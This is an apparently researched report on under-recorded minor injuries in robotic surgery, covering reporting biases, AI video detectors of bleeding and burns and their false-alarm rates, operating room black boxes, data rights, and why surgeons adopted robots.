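The effect of under-reporting depends on which injuries are not recorded. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have surgery and 300 of them have a minor injury. The risk of a complication is 30% without an injury and 40% with one, a true difference of 10 percentage points. The surgeons record only 60 of the injuries.

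- If those 60 are a random selection, the recorded group still has a 40% risk. The other 240 injured patients raise the risk in the "no event" group to about 33%, so the difference shrinks to about 7 points.
- If the surgeons record the 60 worst injuries, with a 60% risk, the remaining 240 have a risk of 35%. The "no event" group then has a risk of about 31%, and the difference grows to about 29 points.

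Surgeons report severe injuries more often than mild ones, so the second pattern is more likely. *A Comprehensive Overview of Intraoperative Complications during Retzius-Sparing Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* found complications during surgery in 2.1% of 1,891 patients, or about 40 people. About seven of those 40 (0.37% of all patients) had after-effects. Surgeons reported the complications themselves, and the paper calls such complications "invariably underreported" in urology. If the surgeons mostly recorded the worse injuries, seven in 40 overstates the risk of after-effects from a typical injury.

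Selective recording therefore makes the ClassIntra result for grade I more reassuring, because recorded scrapes are probably worse than unrecorded ones, and even the recorded ones had no measurable effect. Surgeons who say that a scrape needing no repair makes no difference are probably right about most patients. There is much less evidence that stitched tears make no difference, and none that burns make no difference, because no cohort here analysed burns separately.

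### What a harmless event can reveal

Kazaryan, Røsok and Edwin (2013), in *Morbidity Assessment in Surgery*, argue that surgeons should record events during an operation even when the patient shows no effect. One reason is that the severity of an injury depends partly on luck. Current that escapes through a cracked scissors cover burns whatever is next to it, which could be fat, bowel or a major vessel. If most such burns are small, a hospital that counts only severe ones will take much longer to discover the cracked cover.

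Device faults may appear mainly as minor events. In the ClassIntra cohort, all 12 instrument failures were grade I or II, so a system that collected only events of grade III and above would have missed them all. The teams probably overlooked many more. Instrument failures made up 1.5% of all recorded events in the cohort, which its appraisal contrasts with an incidence of 15% in research using video and sound recordings.

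Near misses are even easier to overlook. Stone, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Development and Interrater Agreement of a Novel Classification System* that systems for classifying adverse events do not always include near misses, which makes it harder for hospitals to assess safety.

### The case against collecting everything

Suppose a hospital performs 500 robotic operations a year, and each involves seven errors with minor consequences, as in the typical rectal operation that Boal and colleagues scored. If staff reported every error, they would file 3,500 reports a year. At 15 minutes each to write and review, these would take 875 hours, about half of one person's working year, and most would be about slight bleeding. Clinicians would have less time for patients, and a reviewer who reads thousands of such reports could easily miss the one about a cracked cover.

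The reporting workload depends on which events must be reported. In the ClassIntra cohort, 19% of patients had a grade I or II event and nothing worse. At that rate, this hospital would file about 93 reports a year, or about 16 if it reported only organ injuries of those grades. Both numbers would rise if staff recorded events more fully, but a hospital could handle either.

A deeper objection is that minor and serious injuries may have different causes. Curtis and colleagues found far more near misses than major events in laparoscopic rectal surgery, but preventing the near misses might not prevent the major events.

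In the Utrecht cases, minor injuries were a warning of major ones at some sites but not at others. Surgeons caused four minor bleeds and one major bleed from the azygos vein, which runs beside the spine in the chest, and two minor and nine major bleeds from the aorta and its branches to the oesophagus. But all four lung tears were minor and all three injuries to the hepatic artery, which supplies the liver, were major, so a careful count of lung tears would not have revealed the risk to the artery.

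### Ten hospitals and ten burns

The burn version of the bowel-tear example shows the value of pooling most clearly. In it, a cracked scissors cover causes a small burn that the surgeon stitches. Suppose ten hospitals each see this once in a year and throw the cover away. This is plausible, since Mues and colleagues found three injuries from failed covers at a single hospital. Each hospital has one harmless case and good reason to blame bad luck.

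If all ten hospitals report their cases to the manufacturer or a shared safety organization, reviewers can look for what the cases have in common. The covers might come from one production batch, which would point to a recall. The scissors might all be near the end of their permitted number of uses, or the surgeons might all have used high power, and each would need a different remedy. Reviewers would need batch numbers, instrument histories and power settings to find the pattern, so ten reports containing only "small burn, repaired" would be of little use. An early report could also prompt the other hospitals to keep their damaged covers for testing.

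Some of the ten hospitals probably won't report their burns. When Peponis and colleagues asked surgeons directly, the surgeons reported about 35% of injuries that needed a simple repair and 13% of those that needed no repair. If each hospital independently had a 35% chance of reporting its burn, there would be about a 75% chance of at least three reports, which might be enough for someone to suspect a common cause. If each had a 13% chance, the chance of at least three reports would be about 14%.

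Waiting for a serious case before reporting a fault also has drawbacks. *Beyond Reported Rates*, a review of gynaecological laparoscopy, singles out heat as the most troublesome cause of bowel injury, because a burn can look harmless at first and leak later. If that happened to one of the ten patients, the manufacturer might not learn of the fault until the patient was gravely ill, and the hospital would have thrown the cover away days earlier.

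Ten reports would not establish how often covers fail, because nobody would know how many burns went unseen or unreported. The burns could also have ten different causes. But the reports would take a few hours of staff time in total, which is little for a fault that could injure a major vessel. Ten reports of tears from a working grasper would probably be less useful. They might show that surgeons tend to leave the grasper in the same blind spot, but surgeons are already advised to keep it in view.

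## Recording damage automatically from video and robot data

During a robotic operation, the hospital can save the camera video, and the robot can log instrument movements, use of electrical current and system errors. In principle, software could search these data for tears, burns and bleeding, so that recording damage would not depend on the surgeon filing a report. Research groups have built such software, mostly to detect bleeding in laparoscopic surgery. In tests, the best programs find about four in five events, but they also raise many false alarms.

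### Training a detector

Surgeons first watch recordings and label each event with its type, severity, start and end. Developers train a model on most of the labelled videos and keep the rest for testing. The model then scores each stretch of new video, and the developers choose the score at which it raises an alert. A person watches each flagged clip and decides whether an injury occurred.

With a lower alert threshold, a detector flags more injuries but also raises more false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of injuries it flags, specificity is the share of injury-free stretches it does not flag, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct.

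A detector's output also depends on the judgement of whoever labelled its training videos. Several recent detectors were trained on videos of 140 laparoscopic gastric bypasses in Strasbourg and Bern, described in *Analyzing the impact of surgical technique on intraoperative adverse events* (Lavanchy, Alapatt and colleagues, 2025). One surgeon labelled all the videos and found 797 adverse events, including 658 bleeds, 117 mechanical injuries such as tears, and 12 burns. About four in five bleeds were in the two mildest of five grades.

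That is an average of 5.7 events per operation, whereas a Canadian team using the same scale on the same type of operation found a median of 12. The surgeons in Strasbourg and Bern may have caused fewer injuries, or the labeller may have left out small ones. If the labeller did leave them out, a model trained on these labels would learn to do the same.

### Detectors for bleeding, tears and burns

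For their review, *Automated Capture of Intraoperative Adverse Events Using Artificial Intelligence*, Eppler, Sayegh and colleagues (2023) found only 13 studies, seven of them on bleeding and one on heat damage. Ten algorithms from four of the studies had a pooled sensitivity of 78% and a pooled specificity of 81%. But these figures combine results for bleeding, problems in eye surgery and abnormal muscle signals, so they are a poor guide to how well software can find a torn bowel.

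*AI-based automated bleeding monitoring in conventional and robot-assisted laparoscopic surgery* (Magara, Sivarasu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of bleeding. Their F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and precision, ranged from 34% to 90%. Some of the studies used simulators or animal organs, and they defined bleeding as anything from a few red pixels to a whole event.

The review also shows why accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, can mislead. One system was 85% accurate but found only 31% of the bleeding. When bleeding is rare, a detector can be right most of the time by reporting no bleeding. BLAIR, a system designed to display its results on a robotic console, had an accuracy of about 91%, which is hard to interpret for the same reason.

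BetaMixer is one of the few systems that detect tears and burns as well as bleeding. Bose, Nwoye and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Mixing Approach for Detecting Intraoperative Adverse Events*, trained it on 80 of the gastric bypass videos, tuned it on 20 and tested it on 40. Its average sensitivity was 81%, and it recognized events about 1.2 seconds after they began. Its F1 score was 0.81 for bleeding, 0.77 for burns and 0.70 for mechanical injuries.

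These scores are a weak measure of how well the model detects minor damage. The researchers weighted F1 by severity, so the mildest injuries counted for less than a fifth as much as the worst, and they calculated precision only for severe events. The number of false alarms for each small tear is therefore unknown. The burn result is also fragile, because 12 burns spread evenly over 140 videos would put only three or four in the test set. The researchers suspect that smoke helped the model recognize burns, but intended cuts also produce smoke.

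Bleeding is easier to find, although blood often stays in view long after the bleeding stops. Mishra, Xu and colleagues (*DBT-Bleed*, 2026) trained a detector on the same gastric bypass videos to separate new, accidental bleeding from leftover blood by following changes over a five-minute clip. It flagged 79% of the clips with accidental bleeding, but its F1 score of 65% implies that about 45% of its alerts were false.

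Colour alone is an even less reliable sign. In *Development of a Deep-Learning Model for Automated Detection and Quantification of Bleeding*, a study of endoscopic spine surgery, a filter for red pixels marked cut bone and intact blood vessels that surgeons did not consider to be bleeding.

Researchers have tested few detectors at a new hospital or on a new type of operation. Mishra's team tested theirs, without retraining, on 192 clips of pituitary surgery performed through the nose. It flagged 90% of the clips with bleeding, and its F1 score rose to 83%. However, two-thirds of the 192 clips contained bleeding, so a detector that flagged every clip would have had an F1 score of 80%. The published figures imply that the team's detector wrongly flagged roughly half of the clips without bleeding.

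Bose's team trained BetaMixer on a single consumer graphics card, so more capable models may well improve on these results, but labelled burns would still be scarce. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) adds that adverse events have no consistent appearance and that it is often unclear where a mistake ends and its consequence begins. Three of the four authors co-founded Scialytics and hold shares in it, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

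Some hospitals already analyse surgical video routinely. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026) describes a platform that automatically analyses video of gallbladder removals at a hospital in Tel Aviv. The study tested whether the platform could document a safety step, in which the surgeon exposes the right structures before cutting. It did not test whether the platform could find damage.

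### Alerts per injury

Most minutes of an operation contain no injury, so false alarms can outnumber true ones even when a detector is right most of the time. Ribbens, Baltus and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning-based detection of electrosurgical device-induced bleeding in laparoscopic videos*, give an example from 45 hernia repairs in the Netherlands. They recorded when the surgeon activated an electrical sealing device, and software checked the video for new blood around its tip.

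Only 21 of 2,623 activations caused bleeding that the surgeon had to stop. The software flagged 17 of the 21 (81%), but it also flagged 22% of the other activations. That amounted to about 570 false alarms, or 34 for every bleed it found. The researchers report a precision of 4.6%, somewhat higher than these counts imply, because they averaged three rounds of testing.

An invented example shows how the numbers change with the detector and the injury. Suppose a hospital records 100 operations of 100 minutes each, and software judges each of the 10,000 minutes separately. The gastric bypass videos contained roughly one tear or burn per 100 minutes, so assume 100 such injuries, each in a different minute, and a detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

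- The detector flags 80 of the 100 minutes with an injury.
- It also flags 20% of the other 9,900 minutes, which is 1,980 false alerts.
- The hospital receives 2,060 alerts for 80 injuries, or about 26 alerts per injury found.

The table varies these assumptions. The burn rows assume one burn per 1,000 minutes, which is also close to the rate in the gastric bypass videos.

| Target | Sensitivity | Specificity | Injuries found | False alerts | Alerts per injury found |
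|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tears and burns | 80% | 80% | 80 | 1,980 | 26 |
| 100 tears and burns, higher alert threshold | 60% | 95% | 60 | 495 | 9 |
| 100 tears and burns, better detector | 80% | 99% | 80 | 99 | 2 |
| 10 burns | 80% | 80% | 8 | 1,998 | 251 |
| 10 burns, better detector | 80% | 99% | 8 | 100 | 13 |

Whether 26 alerts per injury is too many depends on when they arrive. During surgery, the alerts would interrupt the operation about every five minutes, and nearly all of them would be false. After surgery, a reviewer who spent one minute on each alert would need about 34 hours, compared with 167 hours to watch all the recordings. A detector that is useless as an alarm could therefore still help a hospital find injuries that nobody reported.

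### Whether the reviewer recognizes the injury

This arithmetic holds only if a reviewer who watches the right clip recognizes the injury. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch either ordinary videos or the same videos with key organs coloured in by software. Two of the videos showed real injuries to the ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder. The operating surgeon had missed one injury entirely and recognized the other only later in the operation.

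Among surgeons who watched the ordinary videos, only 22.7% identified the first injury and 28.0% the second. Colouring the ureter raised these figures to 40.0% and 50.7%, without a significant increase in false alarms on two videos that showed no injury. Colouring made no clear difference for an injury to the pancreas, which most surgeons in both groups identified. The authors' listed affiliations include Anaut, the company that makes the software.

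The surgeons could watch each video only once, without rewinding, so a reviewer checking a short flagged clip should do better. But if that reviewer recognized only half of the correctly flagged injuries, a detector with 80% sensitivity would add just 40% of injuries to the record.

### What the camera misses and the robot may log

No detector can find damage outside the camera's view, such as a tear from a parked grasper or a burn behind the camera. Ribbens and colleagues' method can also miss bleeding that is hidden behind tissue or that starts in an already bloody area. Magara and colleagues point out that the gas used to inflate the abdomen can press small bleeding vessels closed until the team releases it, when the camera may already be out. Some burns are in view but look harmless until the tissue dies days later.

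Movement data could partly cover what the camera misses. A robot's computer tracks its arms to control them, so it can log where an instrument went even when the camera was pointing elsewhere. With this log and a record of when current was flowing, a reviewer could find moments when an unseen instrument moved or might have carried stray current. The log would not show whether the instrument touched bowel, fat or nothing.

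Researchers have so far used robot data mainly to find errors in technique. *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2026) combines movement data with video for this purpose. In *CARES* (2025), annotators labelled 915 suturing errors in video from 20 da Vinci prostate removals. Almost a third of the video frames contained an error. Many of these errors leave the tissue unharmed, so a hospital that recorded them all as damage would greatly overstate the number of injuries.

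Logs may be more useful for settling disputes about single events. If a surgeon says an arm moved by itself, the log could show whether the hand controls moved at the same moment. The log would be weaker evidence about a cracked scissors cover, because current can leak through the crack while the robot records a normal activation. A faulty sensor could also produce a false log, and the manufacturer may be the only party that knows how to interpret the logs.

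### What staff and patients accept

Patients are more willing than staff to have operations recorded. In the largest recent survey, *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, Slosse, Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues (2026) questioned 699 operating room staff and 132 patients in France about operating room black boxes. Of the patients, 84.8% supported their use. Among staff, 54% of surgical professionals and 63% of anaesthesia professionals said they would feel mistrustful working in a room that had one.

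Most staff expected recording to improve training, but 78% of surgical and 76% of anaesthesia professionals feared the data could be used against them. About 98% wanted clear rules on who owns the data and how it may be used. Few had worked with a black box, so most were judging a system they had not used. Only 36% of the anaesthesia staff and 22% of the surgical staff who opened the questionnaire completed it, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to finish.

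The patients' answers give some basis for the fear of legal use. Of those who had suffered a complication, 70% supported using recordings as legal evidence, compared with 47% of the others. But the researchers recruited through patient associations, and more than a third of the patients had experienced a complication, so the sample was probably not typical.

The urology patients in Kiel, nearly all of whom agreed to video storage, also set conditions. Risch and colleagues found that 95.0% wanted spoken and written information, 84.5% wanted the hospital to anonymize data before passing them on, and 82.0% wanted access to the video themselves. Most (82.8%) wanted access to documentation of complications, which could include an injury the surgeon left out of the operative report. The patients' own surgeons handed out the questionnaires while obtaining consent for surgery, which may have made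 it harder to refuse.

Nurses were more divided. Nippak, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)*, surveyed all 50 nurses on one hospital unit in Ontario, 88% of whom had no experience with the system. Most (58%) agreed that it could improve the safety culture and 28% disagreed, but they were almost evenly split, at 40% to 42%, on whether it would improve communication. Of the nine nurses who added comments, some worried about punishment and lawsuits, and one expected colleagues to become "anxious and distracted", which could harm patients.

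### Who can see the data

No general US law makes the hospital or the manufacturer the outright owner of a robot's logs. Their contract usually sets what the company may collect and what the hospital may download. Both already use some of these data. Intuitive staff helped analyse force measurements from chest operations, and one hospital checked its supply records against the robot's log.

European hospitals have a stronger claim to their robots' data. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products, including medical devices, a right to the data those products generate, with some protection for trade secrets. The right covers raw data more clearly than results the manufacturer's software derives from it.

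Privacy law also restricts recordings that can identify a patient or a member of staff. Slosse and colleagues describe strict French requirements on consent, anonymization and how long hospitals may keep recordings. Anonymization protects people, but a hospital with only anonymous recordings could not add a newly discovered burn to the patient's record or warn the patient. The Strasbourg gastric bypass videos were anonymous, so Lavanchy and colleagues could not find out what happened to those patients afterwards.

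In a US lawsuit, either side can demand relevant video and logs from the other, and can subpoena them from a company that is not being sued. The legal privilege for safety reviews may cover some videos, but it is harder to claim for logs that the robot produces in every operation. Once a lawsuit is likely, whoever holds the data must preserve them, but routine deletion may already have removed them.

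### Whether a detected injury must be reported

Automatic detection can change who knows about an injury and when, although the legal thresholds for reporting stay the same. A US hospital's period for filing a device report starts when its medical staff learn of the event, so an unopened alert probably does not start it. If a nurse or doctor confirms a serious injury on the video, the period starts even if the operating surgeon never noticed the damage. It is less clear whether a hospital could safely let alerts build up unread, and there seems to be no ruling on this.

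What a manufacturer's employees learn likewise counts as the manufacturer's knowledge, so a robot maker that reviewed flagged clips for hospitals could have to report injuries the hospitals had not yet found. Mascagni and colleagues describe liability for surgical AI as an open question.

Confirming most minor damage would create no clear duty to report it under device law, even if the video clearly showed the injury. Confirmation would have the greatest effect in Pennsylvania, where hospitals must also report harmless incidents. A hospital there that performed 500 operations a year like those in the invented example could confirm up to 400 tears and burns. It might class many of them as a normal part of surgery, but it would have to decide each case. Hospitals could avoid this work by not running the software, which gives them a reason not to use it.

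### Whether recording makes surgeons defensive

Some surgeons argue that constant recording would make operations less safe. A surgeon who worries about how a video will look might use more heat than necessary to stop a small bleed, switch to open surgery too early or turn away difficult patients. These choices might not look like errors on the recording. In the French survey, 71% of surgeons expected recording to reduce their autonomy and 84% feared that managers would use it for surveillance.

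These answers show that the worry is common, but there is little evidence on how surgeons actually behave. Siegel, Rotärmel and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency*, reviewed 17 studies of surgical data recorders and could not rule out that people had changed their behaviour because they were being observed. Any such change could be for the better, such as handling tissue more gently, or for the worse. Independent evidence is scarce, because all 17 studies used the same commercial black box and its founder co-authored 13 of them.

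Slosse and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most staff who worked with black boxes thought the devices improved safety. This suggests that some of the fear fades with experience, although hospitals that install the system may already have had more willing staff. Recording could also affect what surgeons report. A surgeon who knows that a video exists has a reason to mention a small tear, but may not bother if they expect software to find it.

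Rules on how recordings are used might reduce defensiveness. In France, 53% of surgical professionals but only 38% of anaesthesia professionals thought that hospitals could avoid the risks by taking precautions. Mascagni and colleagues report that institutions collect more video, and more useful video, when they combine clear policies with incentives such as training credits and legal protection through patient safety organizations. This is evidence that surgeons become more willing to record, but it doesn't show that they operate the same way while being recorded.

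## What makes surgeons adopt the robots they control

Surgeons have used robots in millions of operations, although nobody has a full count of the minor damage the robots cause. Surgeons must therefore have accepted them for other reasons. What surgeons say about robots and when they adopted them both provide evidence of those reasons, though the two sometimes conflict.

### What surgeons say they value

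The FDA's 2013 survey of da Vinci users is now mainly of historical interest. The eleven surgeons who replied credited the robot with less bleeding, fewer complications, less pain, faster recovery and shorter hospital stays, but found the controls hard to learn. Medtech Insight's *FDA Surgeon Survey Finds Variation In Training With da Vinci System* adds that institutions differed in how they trained and monitored surgeons. The FDA surveyed experienced users, which left out surgeons who had tried the robot and given it up.

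Eleven answers are too few to rank patient benefit against cost, comfort or training. Larger surveys have a similar weakness if they let respondents rate every feature as important. To measure how much weight surgeons give each feature, a researcher would have to make them choose between robots, for instance one that restores the sense of touch and one that saves half an hour per operation.

Physical comfort is another reason for surgeons to adopt robots. Park, Lee and colleagues (2010) surveyed laparoscopic surgeons for *Patients Benefit While Surgeons Suffer*, and 87% of the 317 respondents reported physical symptoms or discomfort. That figure may be too high, because most of those invited did not reply and surgeons in pain had more reason to. Still, a surgeon in pain could well be attracted to a robot that lets them sit with their forearms supported.

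Operating with the robot is not always more comfortable for the surgeon. In *Robotic Inguinal vs Transabdominal Laparoscopic Inguinal Hernia Repair*, Prabhu, Carbonell and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 102 patients with groin hernias to robotic or laparoscopic repair. Surgeons reported more frustration with the robot, and the researchers found no advantage in posture. The robotic repairs also took longer, with a median of 75.5 minutes against 40.5. Hernia repair is short, however, and sitting may matter more in a five-hour operation.

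Surgeons have adopted robots without some features they might like. The da Vinci gave them little or no sense of touch for more than two decades, and its use grew throughout. Longer operations did not prevent adoption either. Surgeons also kept taking up robots while patients sued over robotic operations, so they evidently did not wait for the law to settle who was liable.

### How quickly robotic surgery spread

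*Trends in the Adoption of Robotic Surgery for Common Surgical Procedures* (Sheetz, Claflin and Dimick, 2020) followed 169,404 general surgery patients at 73 Michigan hospitals from 2012 to 2018. The robotic share of their operations rose from 1.8% to 15.1% overall, and from 0.7% to 28.8% in groin hernia repair.

Uptake depended heavily on whether the hospital had a robotic programme. In the first year after a hospital began using a robot for these operations, its surgeons did 3.1% of them robotically, and by the fourth year they did 13.1%. This rise is consistent with many surgeons being willing to use a robot and waiting mainly for access to one. But hospitals may also buy robots because their surgeons ask for them, so some of the demand could have come before the purchase.

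The robot also replaced some laparoscopy. The laparoscopic share of operations had been rising by 1.3 percentage points a year before hospitals started robotic programmes, and it fell by 0.3 points a year afterwards. This weakens a common argument that robots spare patients a large incision by replacing open surgery. Patients who would otherwise have had laparoscopy would have had small incisions anyway, so any extra benefit has to come from something else.

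MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* puts da Vinci operations at over 3.1 million worldwide in 2025, more than five times the 570,000 performed in 2014. That is average growth of about 17% a year. In 2025, the number grew by 15% in the United States and 23% elsewhere. Surgeons also have more machines to choose from, as the FDA has authorized more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*.

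Adoption is less advanced in some specialties. *Robotic bariatric surgery in Australia* (Leang, Hensman and colleagues, 2025) covers weight-loss operations recorded in a national registry between 2014 and June 2022. Surgeons did fewer than 30 robotic operations a year until 2018, then 188 in 2019 and 288 in 2021. Over the whole period, 30 surgeons did 910 robotic operations, while all surgeons in the registry did 65,322 laparoscopic ones.

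Those 30 surgeons also did laparoscopic operations, so their two sets of cases can be compared. Gastric bypasses and other complex procedures made up about half of their robotic cases but only 27% of their laparoscopic ones. Operations on patients who had already had weight-loss surgery made up 26% of robotic cases and 21% of laparoscopic ones. The surgeons apparently thought the robot was more useful for difficult work. However, the registry does not record why they chose it for a particular patient, and the availability of a shared robot may also have affected their choice.

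### Adoption before the trials

Surgeons adopted robots before they had randomized evidence. *Robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy versus open radical retropubic prostatectomy* (Yaxley, Coughlin and colleagues, 2016) was the first large randomized comparison of robotic and open prostate removal to be published, and by then American surgeons were already using a robot for most of these operations. In groin hernia repair, the trial by Prabhu and colleagues appeared two years after the robotic share of repairs in Michigan had reached 28.8%.

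Weight-loss surgery followed a similar course. Leang and colleagues write that robotic operations spread despite higher costs and a lack of evidence for better outcomes, and that some published research suggested a higher risk of harm. One such study prompted the registry to form a working group of its robotic surgeons to review the data. But this came more than eight years after Australia's first robotic case, and the surgeons were reviewing their own results.

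One reasonable defence of starting early is that surgeons need practice before a trial can compare the methods fairly. A trial that begins too soon compares experts at laparoscopy with beginners at the robot. The IDEAL framework, which Leang and colleagues cite, addresses this by dividing surgical innovation into stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. A few surgeons refine the technique and publish their results, and a randomized trial follows before general use. Robotic prostate removal and hernia repair, however, came into general use before this kind of trial.

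Strong evidence of serious harm can still change what surgeons do. In *Minimally Invasive versus Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer*, Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 631 women to open or minimally invasive surgery, which was mostly laparoscopic and sometimes robotic. After three years, 99.0% of the women in the open group were alive, compared with 93.8% in the minimally invasive group. American surgeons then used minimally invasive methods for fewer of these operations. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* advises doctors to take such findings into account, but notes that other studies found no significant difference in survival.

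The contrast suggests that surgeons need much less evidence to start using a robot than to stop. A repaired tear that doesn't affect recovery will never produce a result like the one in cervical cancer.

### Injuries in the rectal cancer trials

Two trials of rectal cancer surgery give the most useful randomized comparison of injuries, because both compared the robot with laparoscopy. They counted complications during the operation, which include more than tissue injuries.

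| Trial | Patients analysed | Complications during robotic surgery | Complications during laparoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROLARR (2017) | 466 in ten countries | 15.3% | 14.8% |
| REAL (2022) | 1,171 in China | 5.5% | 8.7% |

Jayne, Pigazzi and colleagues designed ROLARR to test whether the robot reduced the need to switch to open surgery. Surgeons switched in 8.1% of robotic and 12.2% of laparoscopic operations, a difference that could be due to chance. Complications during surgery were almost equally common in the two groups, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference of three percentage points either way. Many of the surgeons had more experience with laparoscopy than with the robot, which could have hidden a benefit of using the robot.

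In the REAL trial, Feng, Yuan and colleagues found that 32 patients in the robotic group had a complication, compared with 51 in the laparoscopic group. The difference was statistically significant, although the trial's main purpose was to measure cancer recurrence.

A difference of 19 patients is modest for an outcome that depends on what surgical teams write down, and the teams knew which method they were using. If surgeons who favoured the robot had failed to record small events in 19 more patients in the robotic group, the true rates would have been about the same. Nothing suggests that they did this, and REAL also found fewer complications after robotic surgery, which is harder to explain by selective recording. Still, randomization does not ensure that teams record every event.

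Both trials also recorded far fewer events than reviewers find on video. In the robotic rectal operations that Boal and colleagues scored, the typical patient had seven errors with minor consequences. About one patient in seven had a complication during surgery in ROLARR, and fewer than one in ten did in REAL. The trials therefore offer some reassurance about injuries that surgeons consider worth recording, but they do not show whether the scrapes and small burns that go unrecorded are more or less common with a robot.

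The prostate trial favoured the robot too. Yaxley and colleagues recorded adverse events during surgery in 2% of robotic and 8% of open operations. However, one surgeon did the robotic operations and another did the open ones, so the comparison is partly between the two surgeons.

### Competition, marketing and training

If surgeons adopted robots without waiting for good safety data, part of the reason is that hospitals usually pay for them. A surgeon who likes operating with a robot gets its advantages without bearing the cost.

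In the hernia trial, the median cost was $3,258 for a robotic repair and $1,421 for a laparoscopic one. *Robotically Assisted vs Laparoscopic Hysterectomy Among Women With Benign Gynecologic Disease* (Wright, Ananth and colleagues, 2013) found that robotic hysterectomies cost $2,189 more than laparoscopic ones and had similar complication rates. American insurers generally pay a hospital no more for using a robot, so the hospital has to recover the extra cost some other way, such as by attracting more patients.

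Competition gives hospitals a reason to try robotic surgery. Wright, Tergas and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Regional Hospital Competition and Hospital Financial Status on the Use of Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, found that patients in more competitive hospital markets were more likely to have a robotic operation. Competitive markets are often in cities, where hospitals also tend to have more specialists, so competition may not fully explain the difference.

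Hospitals' advertising supports the same explanation. *Robotic Surgery Claims on United States Hospital Websites* (Jin, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2011) found that about a third of the hospitals that promoted robotic surgery claimed better cancer outcomes, which research at the time did not support. None of the hospitals mentioned risks, and many used text or pictures from the manufacturer, Intuitive. Martin Makary, a co-author, argued that robots had spread because patients asked for them and doctors wanted to attract patients. Intuitive replied that it could not control hospitals' marketing and that its own information was fair and balanced.

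Robotic surgery can spread without strong commercial competition. NHS hospitals in England have less reason to advertise for patients than American hospitals do, yet the health service plans to expand robotic surgery from about 70,000 operations in 2023–24 to 500,000 a year by 2035. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments, backed the use of 11 robotic systems for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. Competition may still have sped up adoption in the United States.

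Trainees' expectations are another plausible cause. A surgeon who learned to remove a prostate with a robot may have little experience of doing it any other way and will look for a job at a hospital that has a robot. This gives hospitals that want to recruit young surgeons a reason to buy one. The Michigan figures fit this explanation, but they fit competition and patient demand equally well, and they do not include what trainees wanted.

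### How incomplete reports mislead buyers

Even a surgeon who wanted to judge a robot by its safety record would struggle to, because missing reports can bias the comparison in either direction. In an invented example, a hospital does 1,000 robotic and 1,000 laparoscopic operations. Minor injuries occur in 120 of the robotic operations and 100 of the laparoscopic ones, so the robot's true injury rate is slightly higher.

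| Share of injuries reported | Robotic reports | Laparoscopic reports | How the robot looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 100 | Slightly worse |
| 20% robotic, 30% laparoscopic | 24 | 30 | Slightly better |
| 60% robotic, 30% laparoscopic | 72 | 30 | More than twice as bad |

The second row could occur if surgeons didn't report damage because they were unsure whether to blame themselves or the machine. The third could occur if the hospital asked for careful reporting while the robot was new. In both cases a purchasing committee would draw the wrong conclusion even though its count of reports was accurate.

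Damage can stay hidden when robotic operations are misclassified, as happened in the Australian registry. Early versions of its database had no option for robotic surgery, so 426 of the 910 robotic operations were first classed as laparoscopic. The researchers found them only by checking surgeons' own records. Any injuries in those operations would have been counted as laparoscopic, though they would barely have changed the laparoscopic injury rate, which covered more than 65,000 cases. The effect on the robotic record was larger because almost half of its cases were missing.

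The registry recorded organ injuries in two robotic operations (0.2%) and 64 laparoscopic ones (0.1%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bonrath and colleagues saw six tears in the bowel's outer layer in videos of only 54 gastric bypasses. Many such tears would not count as an organ injury, and most of the registry's operations were simpler than a bypass, but the figures suggest that registries of this kind record little minor damage. Leang and colleagues acknowledge that surgeons submit the data voluntarily and warn that under-reporting may be worse while a technology is new, which is when surgeons deciding whether to adopt a robot most need the data.

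The same registry could also have made the robot look too dangerous, because surgeons had used it for harder cases. Patients had complications after 7.0% of robotic and 3.9% of laparoscopic operations, but the rates were 5.0% and 3.9% when the researchers compared 437 pairs of similar patients. The smaller gap could be due to chance, but there were too few complications to rule out a real difference.

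Bursts of device reports, like those in 2013 and 2025, could also mislead a surgeon who saw only the totals into thinking that the machines had suddenly become much more dangerous.

These bursts do not seem to have deterred many surgeons. Robotic surgery kept growing in Michigan after 2013, and da Vinci operations also increased in 2025. Surgeons may have judged, correctly, that the totals were a poor measure of risk. Or they may have ignored the totals, in which case they could also miss a real warning in the database.

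With so many systems on sale, uneven reporting can also distort the choice between manufacturers. A company that encourages hospitals to complain about every small fault will have a worse public record than one that discourages complaints. Buyers who compare only the totals would favor the second company.

### The FDA's draft guidance of 2026

The FDA could improve what surgeons know before they adopt a robot by asking manufacturers for better evidence. According to FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), on September 24, 2026 the agency published its draft guidance on applications to sell surgical robots. Kelly describes a 50-page document that covers clinical data, labelling and training as well as engineering. According to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a post by the device-company insurer Medmarc, it appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject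 from the agency's device centre. The guidance applies to robots under a practitioner's direct control or supervision, but not to autonomous systems or those steered from outside the operating room.

The draft recommends what manufacturers should show about testing in patients and in the laboratory. It is guidance, so even the final version would not bind them. It follows years of argument over how long clinical studies should last. According to FDA's page on surgical systems, the agency cleared robots for operations common in cancer patients, such as prostate and bowel removal, on the basis of 30 days of follow-up. That is long enough to catch most burns that later open into a hole, but a tear that the surgeon stitched would appear in the data only if the study collected that information and the surgeon recorded it.

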